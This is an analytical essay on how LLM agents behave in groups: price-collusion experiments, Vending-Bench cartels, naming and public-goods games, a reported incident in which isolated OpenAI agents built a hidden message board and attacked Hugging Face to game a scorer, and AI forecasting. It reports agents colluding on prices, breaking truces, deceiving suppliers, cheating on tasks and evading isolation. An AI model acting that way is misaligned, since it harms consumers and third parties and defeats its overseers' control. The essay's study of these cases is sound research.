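Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopted it may also have differed from others in ways that affect margins, so the economists used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

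In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only for stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if one of them adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent if both did. If the software had simply been better at setting prices, stations without competitors should have benefited too. It isn't clear from the data how the programs kept margins up. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, raise the possibility that a software supplier could act as the hub of a cartel among its customers.

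### Language models told to maximize profit

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in the market described above. They first tested five models, each as the sole seller, and only GPT-4 found the best price in every run. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once because its advice might "manipulate prices".

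Pairs of GPT-4 agents then competed for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the previous 100 periods, but not the demand formula. It also wrote plans and insights to read in the next period. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions didn't mention collusion, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

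Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told the agent not to do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged "risky or aggressive" experiments and included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales.

Prices exceeded the competitive level under both sets of instructions, each tested in 21 runs. The second set produced an average price of about 1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The first set produced substantially higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. Some of its runs ended above the monopoly price of 1.92, where both sellers would have earned more by charging less.

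The second set of instructions added no new information, since agents with either set could already predict that undercutting a competitor increases sales. Wording mattered in auctions too. When Fish and colleagues reminded two bidders that lower bids bring higher profits, the bidders' average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value. With a reminder that higher bids win more often instead, it was 0.6 per cent.

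Another change in wording had no effect on prices, though in theory it should have lowered them. Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make future retaliation less of a deterrent. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it, and agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Perhaps any mention of the future makes the plans focus on it more.

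In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report a test of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. With the first set of instructions, its average price was 1.79 and its average profit was 27.2. Two sellers who both always charged 1.79 would earn about 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or between sellers. GPT-5.2 still kept prices high, but it gained less from doing so than GPT-4 had.

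### How much retaliation the agents faced

The GPT-4 agents wrote more than 88,000 sentences of plans in the main experiment. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's written reasons may not determine its behaviour, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affected prices. They reset runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it choose a price again. The average price rose by 0.039, or about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by almost the same amount.

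The agents also responded to each other's prices in a way that Fish and colleagues consider consistent with reward and punishment, but the response was weak. With the first set of instructions, if one seller's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the other's was only about 0.01 lower in the next. If this pattern held for larger cuts and one seller lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there, its competitor would eventually lower its own price by only about 0.05. The first seller would then earn about 39 per period instead of 33.7.

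An agent might respond more strongly to a large cut than these averages suggest. But when Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different instructions, the seller encouraged to experiment charged less and earned more. High prices may therefore have depended partly on each agent expecting harsher retaliation than it would have faced.

### Sellers that differ from one another

A common objection is that these experiments use two nearly identical sellers, while real competitors use different software and have different information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. The researchers varied an agent's patience by changing the period over which it had to maximize profit.

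| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
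| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The short-sighted agents' prices suggest that failing to find the competitive price doesn't fully explain why the patient agents charged more. A short-sighted seller has more reason to cut its price and less reason to punish a competitor's cut. A seller who can't see a competitor's past prices can't reliably tell when to retaliate. The Q-learning programs apparently couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal a high price. But a difference in model size did little to lower prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

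These results support the idea that diversity helps contain failures, but only for some kinds of diversity. They also count against premise 5 of the argument from planning, that a capable planner's aims and abilities determine the outcome. The patient agents had the same aims and abilities in both cases, but prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three agents and 3 per cent above it with five.

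Evidence from real markets is still missing. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too new to have produced much public data. The German petrol data concern older software.

### Agents that propose a cartel

Agents can coordinate without messages by dividing a market as well as by raising prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms sold several goods and each came to specialize in different ones. When agents can send messages, some propose a cartel. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on LessWrong, quotes sellers in simulated auctions. One suggested a minimum asking price of $70 "to protect profits", and another wrote, "Avoid undercutting. Align for mutual gain."

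Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, has reported many such proposals. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, and each tries to make as much money as possible. They can email one another. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

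Later models have not become steadily more or less likely to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than its predecessors. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, but the higher volume doesn't fully explain the difference, because a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

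Claude Opus 5 also joined cartels and then cheated on them. It broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The first seller to break a truce can earn the higher profit in the last row of the first table until the others respond. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing up products.

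In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and reported that none colluded, although all three deceived suppliers (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). The models played only four games against one another, and a search for proposals and agreements could miss tacit collusion. They also don't run the business especially well. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the single-player version, while GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428.

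### What the law covers

Recent American cases have mostly concerned shared data and shared software. The Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using confidential data from their competitors. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one seller had less information, which they think supports the theory behind the case. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed the same pricing software. The software didn't share one hotel's confidential data with another, and the court held that the licences did not in themselves restrain trade.

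Neither case settles how the law treats separate programs that learn to keep prices high by tracking each other's prices. American cartel law generally requires an agreement, and the firms may not know what their programs are doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing advice would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no. They quote a Justice Department official who told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a speech doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may have to examine a model's instructions and written reasoning as well as its code and prices.

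### Telling a plan from an emergent outcome

When an agent proposes a cartel and the others accept, high prices are planned, even if the plan later fails because somebody cheats. With Q-learning programs, high prices are emergent. The GPT-4 agents are a mixed case because each planned its own prices, and some wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, but none could set its rival's price and nobody had asked them to cooperate. Some runs ended above the monopoly price of 1.92, which is good evidence that the result was at least partly emergent, because two sellers carrying out a joint plan to maximize profit would have stopped at that price.

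High prices alone can't distinguish these cases, since a seller may also charge too much because it never found a better price. One test is to fix the competitor's price and tell the agent that it is fixed. An agent that had kept its own price high for fear of retaliation should then undercut the competitor, while one that had done so out of habit probably wouldn't. Another test is to force one seller to cut its price briefly and see whether the other retaliates, as Calvano and colleagues did. An agent's written plans are useful evidence if changing them also changes its prices.

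These tests require a copy of the software, or at least control over one seller's prices. Assad and her co-authors could measure how much margins rose at German petrol stations, but they had neither the software nor control over prices, so they could not test whether the programs would have retaliated against a price cut.

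## Populations of language-model agents

A pricing agent with one or two rivals can watch each of them. In a larger population, an agent meets the others only briefly or knows them only as a group, so the population's behavior is harder to predict. Researchers have studied how groups of up to 200 language-model agents settle on conventions, and how members of smaller groups contribute to something that benefits everyone. In July 2026, in a case that nobody designed, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked another company.

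### How agents settle on a name

Many conventions are arbitrary. People can greet one another by bowing or by shaking hands, as long as they do the same thing. The naming game is a simple model of how a group agrees on such a convention with nobody in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025.

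Most runs used 24 copies of one model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same list, usually of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five encounters and had instructions to maximize its own points. The instructions described a game with a single partner and never mentioned a wider population.

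Populations of all four models came to agree on one name, and three of the models did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed, about as quickly once the researchers adjusted for the larger number of encounters.

The agents behaved almost as if they had a fixed rule. In tests of Llama 3.1 with two names, agents repeated their first choice 99.4 per cent of the time if it matched their partner's and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it didn't. A mathematical model whose agents only remember and repeat names reproduces how agreement spread. These language models can reason in words, but in this game they are rule-followers, and the convention emerges in the same way as segregation in Schelling's model city.

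### A preference that first choices don't reveal

Ashery and colleagues also tested which name a population would settle on. They reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and asked each model for its first choice thousands of times, with no history. No model had a statistically significant preference. Yet most populations that played the game settled on M.

| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
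|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Claude's result might be luck, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, but luck can't plausibly explain the other three results.

The preference came from how agents reacted to particular histories. After failing to match its partner twice, an agent based on Llama 3.1 that played M and then Q goes back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that played Q and then M goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Overall, agents choose M about 56 per cent of the time in their third encounter. M is then more likely to produce a match, and agents repeat whatever has produced a match.

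So a tester could find the bias in a single agent by giving it the right histories, but not by asking only for its first choice. To forecast the group's choice, the tester would also need to know how often each history comes up in play, which depends on the other agents. In their second encounter, Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards Q if anything, so a forecast made at that point would have picked the wrong name. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test for bias in groups as well as in individual models, which seems right even if the word "emergent" slightly overstates the result.

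### Committed minorities

In another experiment, the researchers let the population settle on one name, then added agents that always used the other. The right-hand columns of the table show how many of these committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent of the group. With language models, the threshold ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, a majority. Llama 3.1 populations that started with Q switched to M without any committed agents. Comparisons between models are rough, because the Llama 3 agents had a memory of only three encounters and the researchers judged success slightly differently for them. But in each of the three Llama models, M was clearly harder to replace than Q.

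Whoever places the committed agents in the population does the planning, not the agents themselves. They gain influence as the extortioner did, by staying fixed while others adapt. To use them well, a planner has to know which convention the population already favors. One committed agent could turn a group of 48 Llama 3 agents from Q to M, but turning the group back would take six. Among Llama 3.1 agents, a change from M to Q would probably not last once the committed agents were gone, because these populations abandon Q on their own. A planner can therefore choose the outcome here, but the number of committed agents needed depends on the same feedback that produces conventions when nobody is steering. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument from planning, because the planner would need emergence-based reasoning to know how many agents to use.

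### Contributing to a public good

Everyone in the naming game gains from agreement, but agents that share a resource have a reason to take more than their share or leave its maintenance to others. An early test was GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language models drew on a common resource. Smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions, according to a summary in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Corrupted by Reasoning* instead studies how much agents will give.

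Seven copies of a model played the game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so in a group of seven an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Each round, agents also chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't, each with its own pot. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost one and took away three. If everybody contributed everything and nobody punished, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

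| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
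| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models, which are reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, all contributed less than the four ordinary models. In the human experiment on which the game is based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Copies of o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of their decisions, and one explained that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". That reasoning is correct for a single agent in the group without sanctions, but when most of the group acted on it, they earned slightly less than if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

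Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often leads models to choices that are individually rational and collectively harmful, but o3-mini contributed more on average when it had more room to reason, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort. Its earnings still fell because it also punished more harshly, and each punishment destroys four tokens in total. Without punishments, the high-effort agents' contributions would have earned them about 47.5 tokens a round instead of 37. More reasoning also didn't rule out free-riding. Copies of the model gave five tokens or fewer in 7 per cent of their decisions at low effort, in none at medium effort and in 30 per cent at high effort, although the high-effort figures come from a single run.

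Only the o3-mini comparison holds the model constant. Llama 3.3 and o1-mini differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the gap between them may have other causes. The tests also date from early 2025, and newer results are mixed. In the road experiment, for example, reasoning shortened journeys for GPT-5.4 mini. The safer conclusion is that reasoning about a group doesn't by itself produce cooperation, not that it prevents cooperation.

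### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Many tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in software they all used. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

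METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, produced the report with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. The searching agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that they made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to "these extremely restrictive terms". The broad outline is probably reliable, since OpenAI's technical report also describes the message board and the attack, but the more detailed claims about motives are less certain.

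### What one agent planned

The board began when an agent asked for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and started to organize the other agents. It came closer to being a planner than any other agent in these studies. It sent hundreds of assignments, and METR estimates that these made up about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. It raised duplicated effort as a concern and decided to delegate and "not own everything". It also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left that might risk their own tasks in an experiment.

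But the idea for the attack came from the agent that had started the board, not from the organizer. That agent asked whether some data on Hugging Face might be useful. Others took up the question, and two days later one of them found a way in. Before that, only about a fifth of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had already been active on the board for some hours, over 90 per cent soon joined that work. Several new coordinators then appeared, while the original organizer contributed some assignments but seemed to become less involved.

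Few agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. METR had its AI searchers classify why 100 agents joined around the busiest hour, and only 25 had an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons. Nearly all joined at least partly to get information about the scoring. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Each agent that joined gave the next one more reason to join, much as one departure prompts another in Schelling's model.

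### What arose from the exchange

The agents developed their conventions piecemeal. On 9 July, one created a personal mailbox that nobody used. Another had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and other agents then copied the practice. Agents also began to use words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The rules worked less well in another case, when one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead after nobody replied.

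The agents also shared a mistake that they did not correct, even though hundreds of them were comparing notes. Within hours, they had answers that would have passed the test, but a published paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, and the attack was part of that effort.

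METR noticed no free-riding, in contrast to the public-goods experiment. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some took part in experiments that could end their own runs. The volunteers often had little to lose, because many believed they had already spoiled their chances. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned before agreeing. Agents can also usually share information without giving it up, unlike tokens. The incident is evidence against a general tendency of reasoning agents to free-ride, but it didn't replicate the public-goods experiment.

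In the period METR examined, the agents didn't find a general way to fool the scorer. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The organizer's aims shaped much of the work on the board, but neither its aims nor anyone else's explain the attack, contrary to premise 5 of the argument from planning.

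### Whether copies count as separate planners

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The groups in the naming and public-goods games also consisted of copies of one model. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,200 of them are arguably not 1,200 independent planners. They may also understand one another unusually well. METR saw agents grasp messages that seemed far too terse for an outsider to follow, and suggests that one reason may be that they were copies of the same model. The fact that over 90 per cent joined the attack is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for 533 unrelated agents.

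The copies didn't act as a single planner either. They had different tasks, budgets and histories, and they duplicated work, accidentally impersonated one another and sometimes overrode one another's decisions. One refused to take part in the attack because the attack was malicious. Studying copies is also realistic, because developers run very many copies of a few models. The objection limits what these studies show about independent planners, but it strengthens the inference that a lack of diversity makes failures spread.

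An agent that knew it was playing against copies of itself might reason differently. If all seven agents in the public-goods game were certain to make the same choice, each would get 52 tokens if they contributed everything and 40 if they contributed nothing, so contributing everything would be best. The instructions called the others "participants" and "group members", so the models had little reason to consider this.

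### Prompts and training

A simulation's results may only reflect the instructions given to its agents. Ashery and colleagues tried two other styles of prompt and replaced the letters with random strings, and populations of Llama 3 still developed preferences that single agents had not shown at first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and the style of the prompt, and Llama 3.3 kept cooperating while o1-mini kept defecting. These checks make it less likely that the wording produced the results, but in both studies the researchers chose the game and what the agents could see. In the pricing and road experiments, a sentence or two changed the result, which is a reason for caution about any single set-up.

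The agents in the July incident formed a group without being prompted to. Their instructions were to solve their tasks in one specified way. This is the best evidence that such coordination can arise without a researcher suggesting it, although training may have had some of the same effect as a prompt. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

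OpenAI traces the habit of leaving messages to May 2026, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began leaving notes too, and OpenAI trained the internal research model while that first message board existed. In early July, OpenAI replaced the software, which erased the messages. Within days, agents had found a new way to leave them. The agents may have learned during training that such boards were worth looking for. If so, the feedback ran through training as well as through the messages.

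### Talking about a group and modelling it

Agents that write about "peers" and "the collective" don't necessarily have a working model of the group. In the naming game, the agents had no information about the population and gave their answers before their reasons, so the experiment provides little evidence about planners. In the public-goods game, GPT-4o sorted the agents' explanations into types. Cooperative agents gave cooperative arguments far more often than defecting agents did, but that might mean only that the agents' explanations matched their choices.

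A better test would change what an agent believes about the group and see whether it acts differently, much as Fish and colleagues changed their pricing agents' plans. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The organizer's behaviour is still suggestive, because it looked for agents with little budget left on the grounds that they had less to lose. That requires at least a rough idea of how the others would weigh a request.

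Other agents modelled their situation badly. Some noticed that their environments occasionally reset, decided after a few cases that the resets came at regular intervals, and urged others to prepare for the next one, which didn't come when they expected. The agent that started the board made a more basic mistake. When others began to post, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It seems not to have realized that its own request for help had prompted them.

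## Forecasting the world: how well an AI can model the whole

The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged even their own message board. The argument from planning requires an AI that can model the wider world much better, and a more capable AI might do so. The best evidence on how well AI predicts real events comes from forecasting tournaments, and in 2026 AI systems roughly matched some of the best human forecasters.

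### The record in 2026

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports earlier market-question scores of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this lead had disappeared by July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Across all questions, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time.

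Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI that repeats a market price uses the traders' knowledge and needs no model of its own.

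The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by recruiting people for each tournament. In spring 2026, ten of its "Pro" forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' answers. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bot team scores

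100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the bots gave a probability of 60 per cent and the Pros gave 75 per cent, the bots would score about −22. The right-hand column of the table shows the average scores converted into probabilities.

| Season | Bot team's average score | How much less probability the bots typically gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
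| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, in which Wilson (2026) found that the remaining gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual Pros did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

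An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours on it and beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months.

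The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple automated tools. They thought much of the error in the best human forecasts was irreducible. The scores so far are consistent with their prediction, because the bots have caught up without pulling clearly ahead. But the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year, and the results don't show that they will stop there. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the bots can still improve considerably, partly because some of their failures have mundane causes, such as being unable to read certain web pages.

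### What tournaments leave out

A planner needs to know what will happen if it acts a certain way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute expected this ability to improve gradually and thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters.

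Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a planner. If recessions lead voters to replace their governments, a change of government is evidence of a weak economy, whether or not the new government does any harm. A planner deciding whether to help the opposition win must separate the effects of a victory from what it would indicate about the economy.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a forecasting system that took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system's output included the caveat that the country lacks the routine surveillance needed to measure such a change, so nobody may be able to score the forecast even in 2040.

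According to Telling the Future, AI can base almost every part of a forecast on detailed analysis and historical base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). This is the bots' greatest strength, but it may also help less when the forecaster intervenes. Those rates may change when a powerful agent starts doing something new, for the reason Lucas gave about economic policy.

### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

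AI Impacts, a research group, argued in 2023 that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. The logistic map, a simplified equation for a breeding population, is an example. At r = 4, a small error in the starting population doubles each generation on average. Someone who knows the population to one part in a million can forecast for about 20 generations before the error is as large as the population, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Measuring it a million times more accurately adds only another 20 generations.

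Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts used pinball as a physical example. If each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an initial error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces. A better computer can't help much, and measuring the ball's initial position more precisely soon becomes impossible.

Hindustan Times notes that weather forecasts become random after about 15 days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that each gain in measurement precision might extend atmospheric forecasts by less than the one before, because errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest. There could then be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, however precise the measurements.

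We know much less about how close human forecasters are to any such limit in politics or economics. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Both groups presumably had access to much the same news, so the ordinary forecasters were limited mostly by their skill. A more skilled AI might be able to forecast even further ahead.

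Chaos also leaves some useful facts predictable. Nobody can predict the logistic map's population after 100 generations, but at r = 4 it will be above half its maximum about half the time. A planner can use averages like this. It also does not need to foresee the distant future to defeat its rivals, as long as it sees slightly further than they do.

### When a forecast changes the result

A planner that publishes its forecasts, or acts on them in public, can change what it is forecasting. Suppose that turnout at an election responds to a trusted forecast as follows, with both expressed as shares of the electorate:

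turnout = 0.4 + 0.3 × forecast

A forecast f produces a turnout of 0.4 + 0.3f, so a forecast of 40 per cent produces a turnout of 52 per cent, and a forecast of 80 per cent produces 64 per cent. The forecast comes true only if f equals 0.4 + 0.3f, which makes f 0.4/0.7, or about 57 per cent.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever people's response to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Turnout can't be below a forecast of zero or above a forecast of 100 per cent, so if it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere in that range. The proof doesn't cover Arthur's bar-goers, because they all go or all stay home depending on which side of 60 the shared forecast falls.

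The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. One method is to publish the last result as the next forecast. With the turnout rule, the forecasts go from 40 per cent to 52, 55.6 and 56.7, and soon settle at about 57. In the crop market with no accurate forecasts for sale, the same method fails because each price swing is twice as large as the last. A forecaster could announce the normal price instead, but would need to know how farmers respond.

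Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published, because people act on the forecast. Suppose 5 per cent of a bank's customers withdraw their money when a trusted forecaster predicts 5 per cent, and 95 per cent do so when the forecaster predicts 95. Either forecast would be accurate, so by choosing between them the forecaster in effect decides whether the bank survives. Checking past accuracy would not reveal this power. But the power depends on the customers' trust, and a second forecaster with an equally loyal audience could undo it.

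### When planners try to predict one another

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a result that is more troubling for a world with many planners. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* concerns games such as matching pennies, in which Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ.

If Ann thinks Bob will show heads with a probability of 0.6, her best move is to show heads for certain. If Bob foresees this, he shows tails for certain, making Ann's forecast badly wrong. Both forecasts can be right only if each player mixes heads and tails in the proportions that leave the other indifferent between the two, which in the ordinary game are half and half.

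Foster and Young added small random amounts to the payoffs and told each player only their own. Ann might now be indifferent only if Bob shows heads with a probability of 0.503, and Bob can't know that number. Her forecast will almost never equal it exactly, so she almost always has a strictly better move and, being rational, makes it. The same is true of Bob. But players who make definite moves can't both be predictable, because the one about to lose would switch. Foster and Young proved that perfectly rational players in such games cannot learn to predict one another even approximately, whatever learning method they use.

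The result has limits. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs give some weight to the strategies their opponents use. Foster and Young's random payoffs make that condition impossible to meet. Foster and Young later showed that players who are slightly less than perfectly rational, and who test and occasionally discard theories about their opponents, can predict well most of the time.

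The players also have only each other's moves to learn from. An AI would be in a far better position if it had a copy of its opponent's software, as the adversary did against KataGo, or if it faced people too slow to anticipate it. The limit is most serious for several AIs of similar ability that hide their aims from one another, because each one's model of the whole may be wrong about the other planners.

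### Acting without a complete forecast

A planner may not need to predict everything. Gwern Branwen argues this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the claim that AI can't greatly surpass people because many problems become steeply harder as they grow. The essay is about computing time and doesn't address chaos, but several of its arguments apply to both.

One reply is that an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always read its location. Branwen also quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

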